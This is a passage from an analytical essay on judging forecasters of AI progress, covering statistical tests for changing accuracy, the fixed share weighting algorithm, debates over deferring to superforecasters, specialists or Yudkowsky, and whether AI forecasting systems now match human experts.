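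Rossi found this with the fluctuation test, described in Giacomini and Rossi's *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (2007). For each question, we subtract forecaster B's penalty from forecaster A's. We then add up the differences within a moving window of m questions and divide the sum by σ√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for any correlation between them. We plot the result as the window moves along the record. If the line crosses a boundary above or below zero, we reject the hypothesis that A and B were equally accurate throughout.

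The line has many chances to cross a boundary by luck, so the boundaries must be wider than for a single test. One test at the 5% level uses a threshold of 1.96. Giacomini and Rossi's version for monitoring results as they arrive uses

√(2.7955² + ln(t/T)),

where T is the number of results when monitoring began and t is the number now. The threshold starts at 2.80 and reaches 2.92 when the record has doubled in length.

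Suppose A gives 10% to each of a series of AI developments and B gives 25%, close to the averages of the XPT's superforecasters and experts on four AI outcomes. If 25% of the developments happen, B is perfectly calibrated, but B's average Brier score is only 0.0225 better than A's. B would need about 260 independent questions to have an even chance of reaching a threshold of 2.80. If half the developments happen, about 19 would be enough. So only an extreme surprise would show up in a record as short as the XPT's 38 resolved questions, many of which were related. Giacomini and Rossi's example used 145 quarters of European economic data, in windows of 70.

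They also offer a test for one abrupt switch, which can estimate when it happened. But it searches only the middle 70% of the record, so with 40 questions it could not date a switch during the last six, and recent switches are the ones a panel would most like to know about. Martins and Perron (2015) suggest simpler tests for a shift in the average score difference in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, but these don't solve the shortage of questions either.

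### Predicting who will do better next

The fluctuation test looks for changes in the past. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask instead whether anything known today predicts which forecaster will be more accurate next time. For AI, the clue might be whether capabilities rose faster than their trend in the previous quarter. Let h be 1 if they did and 0 if not, and fit

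A's penalty − B's penalty = a + bh.

If a and b are both close to zero, neither the past average nor the clue helps us choose. If a is −0.01 and b is 0.05, we should prefer A after ordinary quarters and B after fast ones.

In a simple version of the test, we multiply the number of questions by R², the share of the squared score differences that the fitted line explains. The result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 5.99. If the line explains 5% of the squared differences, we need at least 120 questions to reach that threshold. In simulations with 368 months of data where one month's score difference modestly predicted the next, the test detected this pattern only a little more than half the time.

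Giacomini and White warn that the test can miss a real pattern if we leave out the right clue, and that adding irrelevant clues weakens it. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that for many common kinds of data, two forecasts can't be equally accurate in the sense the test assumes, so a significant result may not reflect a fair comparison.

A panel can adjust the weights it gives forecasters without first proving that their ranking has changed. *Forecast Evaluation Tests* similarly separates judging past accuracy from choosing which forecaster to use next, because past accuracy may be a poor guide to that choice when conditions are changing.

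### The fixed share algorithm

The usual way to learn from outcomes is Bayesian updating. After each question resolves, we multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This works well if one forecaster is best throughout. But after a regime change, someone with a long and excellent record may have so much weight that nobody else can catch up for years.

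Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy called fixed share, which adds one step. In a common version, after the Bayesian update we take a small share α of the total weight and divide it equally among all n forecasters:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/n.

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that setting α to 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. Setting α to 1 gives every forecaster equal weight forever.

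Suppose A starts with odds of a million to one over B, and then a series of events occurs, each of which A had given a 10% chance and B a 25% chance. Each event multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. With ordinary updating, A is still barely ahead after 15 events, and B takes the lead at the 16th.

With a 5% share, A's weight can't exceed 97.5% (0.95 + 0.025), or odds of 39 to one, however good A's record is. If A starts at that ceiling, B takes the lead at the fourth event.

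| Events that have occurred | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 60.8% |

Nearly all of this speed comes from the ceiling, since ordinary updating from 39 to one would also put B narrowly ahead at the fourth event.

A million-to-one record can be easier to earn than it sounds, so a ceiling may be less unfair than it seems. If A gives a 90% chance that an event won't happen and B gives 75%, the odds in A's favor rise by a factor of 1.2 when it doesn't happen. A could therefore reach a million to one after 76 such questions on which nothing dramatic happened.

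### What the guarantee covers

Fixed share comes with a guarantee. With hindsight, we could pick the best forecaster for each stretch of the record and add up their penalties. Using the logarithmic score and equal starting weights, the pooled forecast's total penalty exceeds this sum by at most

(k + 1) ln n + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)),

where T is now the number of questions and k is the number of times the best forecaster changes. This form follows from a bound in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017). It holds for any sequence of outcomes, so we needn't assume anything about how the world works.

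With two forecasters, 100 questions and one change, the limit is 9.4 for a 5% share and 7.0 for a 1% share. A loses 0.92 more than B on each event that happens, so 9.4 equals A's extra loss over about ten such events. The guarantee is useful over hundreds of questions but allows a lot of error over the few dozen an AI panel might have.

The comparison is only with the panel's own members, so it doesn't protect against an error they all share. Herbster and Warmuth point out that the algorithm doesn't find the best way to divide the record, so we can't use a change in the weights to determine when a regime ended. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that haven't been scored, such as those about extinction.

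Someone still has to choose α. Setting it to 5% means expecting a reshuffle about once every 20 updates. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows how to learn α from the data, with the same extra loss as learning how often a biased coin lands heads. But a record with only one or two changes provides little data to learn from. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* avoids the choice by setting α to 1/t at question t, which works for any number of changes. By the hundredth question α is only 1%, so this method suits AI poorly if changes of regime are becoming more frequent.

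### When one surprise counts as four

If the four events in the example were one new model's high scores on four benchmarks, the algorithm would still count each score as separate evidence for trusting B.

A rough correction is to raise the combined probabilities to the power m/4, where m is the effective sample size, and apply the 5% share once to the whole batch. With an average correlation of 0.3, four events count as 2.1 independent ones, and B's weight rises from 2.5% to only 17%. If the events are fully correlated, it rises to 8%. Counting them separately raised it to 61%, which would have made B the panel's leader because of one product launch.

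The correction for correlation also applies to the old record. If A's 76 quiet questions had an average correlation of 0.1, they provided as much evidence as about nine independent questions, and A's million-to-one odds shrink to about five to one. Two independent surprises would then be enough to put B ahead, even without a share.

### The cost of false alarms

A panel that tests for a change every month at the ordinary 5% level will often find one that isn't there. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. Comparing many forecasters with each other adds more false alarms. A panel of 60 has 1,770 pairs, so even if everyone were equally skilled, about 88 pairs would show a significant difference.

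Real changes are also rare. Suppose the ranking changes in one year out of ten, and an annual test catches half of those changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the years without a change. About 53% of its alarms would be right. With monthly tests that give a false alarm in 46% of the years without a change, only about one alarm in five would be right, even if the tests caught every real change.

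The harm from a false alarm depends on how the panel responds. Let k be the number of questions at which skill and luck matter equally. If k is 20 and the panel wrongly discards 100 old questions and keeps ten new ones, the reliability of a forecaster's record falls from 0.85 to 0.33.

Fixed share causes a smaller but constant loss of accuracy. With a 5% share, if A is better and no events happen for a long time, A's weight settles at 87% and B's at 13%. The panel's logarithmic penalty on each question where no event happens is then 0.022 higher than if it had used only A's forecasts. That is a reasonable loss to accept for being able to change course quickly.

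### Questions that resolve late

The order in which questions resolve can also cause a false alarm. A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2028 can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Suppose A gives each of 20 such events a 10% chance, B gives each 25%, and A is right. If two of the events happen early, the results at that point favor B by 6.25 to one. Once the other 18 questions resolve "no" at the deadline, the full results favor A by about four to one. A panel should therefore wait and score all the questions with the same deadline together.

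A panel should date each result from when the forecaster made the forecast, not from when it resolved. A forecast made in 2024 that resolves in 2027 is evidence of how good the forecaster was in 2024.

Repeated long-range forecasts also overlap. If people forecast every month what will happen a year later, forecasts made less than 12 months apart depend partly on the same news. Giacomini and White's test allows for this correlation, but two years of monthly scores may still provide only as much evidence as a few independent results. A panel could score its members sooner on how well they predict the panel's own future forecasts, but this rewards conformity, as reciprocal scoring does.

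### Forecasters who join or leave

The simplest way to add a newcomer to a panel of n members is to give them a starting weight of 1/(n + 1) and reduce everyone else's weight in proportion. If the newcomer has a record elsewhere, the panel can discount it with the transfer formula and adjust the starting weight accordingly. Starting at zero would be a mistake, because Bayesian updating can never raise a weight of zero, and under fixed share the newcomer would have no weight until the first redistribution.

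When a member skips a question, the panel can treat them as having given the pooled forecast, so the result doesn't affect their weight. Otherwise members could protect a high weight by avoiding difficult questions, or lose it by going on holiday. The regular 5% share still moves an absent member's weight towards the average, with about 60% of the gap remaining after ten updates.

If panel members tend to quit after bad results, the average record of the remaining members improves even though nobody has become more skilled. The panel should keep the scores of those who leave, to avoid mistaking this for progress and in case they return.

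### A procedure for an AI panel

Such a panel could ask all its members 12 new questions each quarter, with deadlines within six months. Three could be about AI capabilities, three about revenue and investment, three about government decisions, and three about jobs and public opinion. If questions in the same group have a correlation of 0.3 and the groups are independent, the 12 provide as much information as 7.5 independent questions. Twelve questions about capabilities alone would provide only as much as 2.8.

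Over a year, this gives an effective sample size of 30 if surprises are independent from quarter to quarter, but only 11 if questions in the same group stay correlated all year. With the values of k from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the reliability of one year's record would be between 0.33 and 0.68. The panel would need several years to rank its members with much confidence.

The panel should favour questions that members disagree on, and include some that optimists about AI progress are likely to get wrong, so that a fixed outlook isn't mistaken for skill. For quantities such as the time horizon, members should give a range as well as a yes-or-no probability, since yes-or-no scores can fail to show that a forecast was far too high.

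The panel can update its weights once a quarter, after adjusting each group of questions for correlation, and then apply the share once. If it applied the share after every question, the weights would become more equal just because the panel had asked more questions. AI has had perhaps two breaks in the 28 quarters since the start of 2020, which suggests a share of about 7%. This estimate is rough, because a break in AI may not change the ranking of forecasters, and a political change could alter that ranking without a break in capabilities.

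Resetting the weights completely is rarely worth the loss of information. A partial reset makes sense if the score differences cross a threshold that accounts for repeated testing, the change appears in at least two groups of questions, and there is a plausible cause, such as governments starting to restrict AI. The panel could then move everyone's weight halfway to equal, once. In a panel of two, a forecaster with 97.5% of the weight would drop to 74%, and two more surprises like those in the example would put the other forecaster ahead.

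The panel should publish the plain average of its members' forecasts alongside the weighted average. If the weighted average hasn't done better after two or three years, the panel should return to equal weights.

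## Should generalists, AI specialists or AI systems get the most weight?

AI specialists have earned more weight than generalists on how fast AI will improve, but no group has a record that settles how dangerous it will be. People who argue about this mostly accept the forecasting scores but disagree about what else can justify trust, such as good arguments, long study of the subject, or excellent results on ordinary questions.

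### Larsen's case against deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in a 2026 forum discussion that hearing superforecasters' views on AI risk should be "basically no update", meaning that it should hardly change our own. Larsen sees four good reasons to defer to someone: they have a good record in exactly the subject at hand, they belong to a field that selects strongly for true beliefs about that subject, their arguments tend to hold up when we check them, or they are honest and much more intelligent than we are. The second reason applies to mathematicians, because others can check their proofs. Larsen defers far less to philosophers and sociologists, and thinks none of the four reasons applies to superforecasters on AI.

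The argument from superforecasters' record is the best supported, since they underestimated AI's benchmark scores more than experts did. Larsen also doubted that they would have done well on real-world effects such as revenue, but knew of no systematic forecasts to check. Todd's comparison includes one such forecast, which was too low. However, the revenue figure in *AI 2027* was also too low. Larsen adds that the top scorers in the AI Digest's 2025 survey seemed to be AI risk specialists, but acknowledges that this impression came from recognizing names and that superforecasters might not have entered.

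One commenter guessed that 30 to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time, because few people ever make the hundred or so forecasts required. This is a bold guess, because if superforecasters are the top 2% of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, and AI safety staff vary in skill as much as those volunteers did, the staff average would have to be 1.5 to 2.3 standard deviations above the volunteers' average. An employer could test the guess by entering its staff in a forecasting tournament.

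Larsen had discussed AI with a few superforecasters and found them smart and reasonable, but not very knowledgeable about it. Their main argument was that new technologies have a low base rate of causing extinction. (A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases.) A former Metaculus employee said that professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

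These are anecdotes, and better evidence points the other way. The sceptics in the 2023 project on the roots of disagreement, most of them superforecasters, studied the arguments for eight weeks and were not convinced. Some superforecasters may still give low estimates because they don't know the arguments. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, so readers can judge for themselves.

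### Starting with generalists and updating

One participant in the same discussion defends superforecasters as a starting point, because estimating AI risk requires judgments about technology, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt AI, and nobody has a tested record in all three. The participant accepts that superforecasters forecast AI benchmarks badly and that we should shift some trust to the specialists who did better. But we should first ask which questions the specialists did better on, and whether those resemble the question we care about. The participant wanted someone to work through the mathematics.

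Suppose superforecasters start with two-thirds of the weight and specialists with one-third. If the four AI outcomes in the XPT had a correlation of 0.3, they favoured the specialists by about 9 to 1, which would raise the specialists' weight on capability questions to 82%.

For questions about extinction, we also need the chance, t, that whoever understands capabilities better also understands the danger better. If the two are unrelated, the original weights should stand. The specialists' weight is then

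t × 82% + (1 − t) × 33%.

The last column of the table applies these weights to the XPT's median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

| Chance that the capability results carry over (t) | Weight on specialists | Average of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 45% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 58% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 82% | 2.5% |

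Giving superforecasters no weight would raise the estimate to 3%, so the whole dispute changes it by a little more than a factor of two. Averaging log-odds instead would widen the range to 0.8–3%. The starting weights are invented, but the calculation shows that people who agree about the benchmark results can still disagree about t, because those results provide no evidence about it.

### Is it circular to judge people by their arguments?

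According to the reply, Larsen's reasoning is also circular, because Larsen justifies ignoring superforecasters on the grounds that they disagree with Larsen's own views about how to reason well about AI.

Larsen answered that good arguments are a legitimate reason to trust someone, and that we can only assess them with our own judgment. If superforecasters' arguments seem weak to us, we have one less reason to defer to them, but their track record and how they were selected have to be considered separately. Larsen also denied rejecting base rates altogether. The difficulty is choosing the right one, and Larsen thinks an AI more intelligent than people is more like a new species than an ordinary technology.

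Both sides are partly right about circularity. Suppose I am 80% confident in an argument and meet someone who rejects it. I think this person is equally likely to be a good judge, who gets such things right 80% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Their disagreement should lower my probability that they are a good judge from 50% to 39%, so Larsen is right that disagreement can count against trusting someone. But it should also lower my confidence in the argument from 80% to 68%. My reasoning becomes circular if I lower only my trust in the person.

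Choosing between the two base rates is harder, because forecasters haven't been scored on how well they choose comparisons. But they can give weight to both. If the comparison with a new species implied a 30% risk and the comparison with ordinary technology implied none, someone who gave the first a 10% chance of being right should put the risk at 3%. To reach the superforecasters' 0.38%, they would have to give the new-species comparison only about a 1.3% chance.

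Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests why superforecasters might rely too heavily on comparisons with ordinary cases. People who forecast events a few months away learn to assume that things will change more slowly than expected. This assumption improves their scores on short-run questions but could mislead them over decades, and they get too little feedback on long-range questions to unlearn it. This fits forecasters' underestimates of AI capabilities. But the same assumption would have improved their forecasts about public concern over AI and Chinese centralisation, where they expected society to react sooner than it did.

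Larsen wants people to defer less in general, because a group learns more when each member tries to understand the subject and states their own view. If everyone copies everyone else, a mistake can spread without anyone checking it. According to the reply, people who reason for themselves still choose what to read and whom to talk to, so the AI safety community can still fall into groupthink. The reply's proposal is that people argue from their own views but let other people's views influence what they do. People would then keep sharing independent opinions, and nobody would have to act on their own view alone.

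### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

People have also used old forecasts to discount a very high estimate of AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments that AI could destroy humanity, published an essay in 2022, "Death with Dignity", that presented this outcome as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022) replied in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology was at best fairly mixed. Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap within one project, without needing much computing power.

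Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, but concluded that Yudkowsky's track record at least cancelled out this advantage. Yudkowsky's estimate should therefore get no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

Garfinkel later conceded that the essay had done little to support that conclusion and should have explained how the examples were chosen. Garfinkel had read old papers and mailing lists, picked the predictions that came to mind first, and called them "cherry-picked" instead of doing a full count.

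How strongly failed predictions count against a forecaster depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone made 20 major predictions, each with 80% confidence, and a critic presents three that failed. If the critic picked three at random, the failures favour a 50% success rate over calibration by about 16 to 1. If the critic searched all 20 for failures, even a calibrated person would have at least three misses 79% of the time, so the same examples favour overconfidence by less than 1.3 to 1. Garfinkel's evidence falls somewhere in between, because the predictions were prominent but not a random sample.

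Garfinkel still thinks Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction is relevant, although some readers compared it to a bad school essay, which nobody should hold against an adult. He thinks so because few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. The prediction also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one, which is a good reason to give it more weight than a failed prediction about something else. But it is more than 20 years old, and Yudkowsky may have learned from it.

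Garfinkel also argues that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is. Pioneers may become attached to their idea, or may have been early only because they were too confident before the evidence arrived. People who were sceptical and were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds.

### Ngo and Shah on what deference is for

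The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied to Garfinkel that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that many researchers have no comparable list of failures only because they never made a big claim. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but thinks people mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously. He thinks Yudkowsky did very well on that measure, because many people in effective altruism moved towards his views over the following decade. That shift is evidence of Yudkowsky's influence and possibly of his insight, but the community could have moved in the wrong direction.

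Ngo raises a further problem with comparing track records. Some people report their own beliefs, while others first adjust their estimates towards everyone else's. The second group will usually score better. If we trust them for that reason, we defer to people who are deferring to others, and we give little weight to those who supplied the ideas.

Garfinkel answered that originality and accuracy are different. Even after people agree that AI risk is serious, it matters whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point about choosing what to fund. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. On that estimate, preventing extinction from pandemics matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of futures.

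Ngo's answer was to divide resources among worldviews instead of adopting one person's numbers. The arithmetic partly supports this, because the exact probability Yudkowsky states matters little once it is extreme. If we give his view 10% of the weight and a 50% estimate the other 90%, pandemic work matters in about 45% of futures whether he says 99% or 99.99%. But the weight we give him still matters, since raising it to 30% lowers the figure to about 35%. Shah made this objection too, noting that cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of all resources.

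By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed on more than at the start. Ngo thought we should ideally judge people by how well their past advice would have worked, and treat the accuracy of their beliefs as a stand-in for that. Shah accepted the ideal but thought it very hard to apply, because people state beliefs much more often than they recommend policies, and we can rarely see what would have happened if someone had followed their advice.

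Larsen and Garfinkel both use past forecasting errors to discount estimates of AI risk, but in opposite directions. Anyone who discounts superforecasters' low estimates because of their errors about AI benchmarks should also discount Yudkowsky's high estimate because of his error about nanotechnology, unless they can explain why one error is more relevant than the other.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

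AI systems might remove the need to choose between generalists and specialists, since they combine broad and technical knowledge and can answer thousands of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

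The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

ForecastBench has two types of question. The institute generates "dataset questions" automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market questions" from prediction platforms. AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. This is unsurprising, because software is good at looking up data and calculating base rates. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

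"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally accurate". For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a system exactly as accurate as superforecasters would show a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The institute also hasn't collected superforecasters' predictions since 2024, so it estimates how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that these estimates become less reliable over time.

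Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to that old baseline. In 2024 the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, which supports this objection. Good Judgment also disputes that the market questions require much judgment. These included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

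The company also suspects that the systems copy market prices. In earlier tests, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Nobody has established whether the current leaders do the same. Copying may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate forecast of next month's inflation, but it would make a system's record nearly useless for judging its estimate of extinction risk, because extinction has no reliable market price to copy.

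Good Judgment's own evidence is less convincing. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did about as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, and it risks an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score if it is wrong. Good Judgment also reports that it consistently beats the market on these decisions. That would be better evidence than one success, but the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

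### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same current questions. Ten "Pros", who are forecasters with strong records, compete against a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The spring figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

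| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. It is consistent with a true lead of five points for either team, so the summer result is weak evidence about which team was better. But the larger change is clear, because the Pros were far ahead in mid-2025 and a year later nobody could show that they were ahead. In July 2026, Good Judgment said the Pros had led every competition "by a large margin", which was true of 2025 but not of 2026.

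The best people still had an advantage as individuals. Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so many systems were adding errors that didn't cancel out.

Metaculus also runs a public contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which a bot's rank depends on who it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring, but also 33rd out of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Specialised systems did better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster, had written that language models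 couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks the models are close, but also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring.

### Does the AI systems' success carry over?

Almost all of these questions were short-run. The spring tournament, for example, had 297 scored questions about events between January and May. AI systems can answer so many questions that luck hardly affects their records. But if the transfer correlation is low, even an unlimited record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how accurate they would be on a new kind of question.

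Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top people on ordinary questions, and asks how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. One example is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional. Experts there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and they are working on a new test.

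This weakness matters for AI risk because the most useful estimates are often conditional. LEAP's survey, for instance, asked how likely a catastrophe would be if progress were rapid. Governments also need to know whether a policy would reduce the risk, which is even harder to estimate. Alexander describes an approach in which an AI forecasts many combinations of circumstances and then changes only the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to find out, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

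Alexander reports that the best AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI progress every year, just as the best human forecasters have. One example is the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Some experts he consulted doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. Still, an AI system that makes the same errors as people gives us little help in correcting them.

AI systems might eventually gain a larger advantage over human forecasters on questions about AI than on other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that a sports result depends partly on chance that no forecaster could foresee, while some questions about AI may depend almost entirely on facts that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could work out. If so, a tie between people and machines on ordinary questions may tell us little about how they would compare on questions about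 AI, because chance limits how far ahead the better forecaster could get there. Current systems haven't shown such an advantage.

### What would settle the disagreements

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish within a year or two. Specialists' lead so far is mainly on capabilities, and Nardo doubts that it extends to politics and culture. To support giving specialists most of the weight, Larsen's side would need to show that they also do better on revenue, regulation and AI accidents. Defenders of superforecasters would need to show that superforecasters have stopped underestimating AI, but their time-horizon forecasts in spring 2026 suggest that they were still doing so.

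Supporters of AI systems would need results comparing the systems with teams of superforecasters, first on questions where the systems can't see a market price, then on conditional questions and questions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment worries that the round will repeat the old design. Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky needs a full list of Yudkowsky's major predictions, including the successes, and similar lists for the researchers people might trust instead.

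We won't soon be able to use forecasting scores to settle whether advanced AI is more like a new species or a new technology, or how much credit Yudkowsky should get for seeing the problem early. People have to decide whose arguments to trust on these questions. Researchers could at least test whether judging arguments is a good way to choose forecasters. They could ask specialists and generalists to rate anonymous arguments about AI events due within a year, then check whether the people with the highest-rated arguments made the best forecasts.
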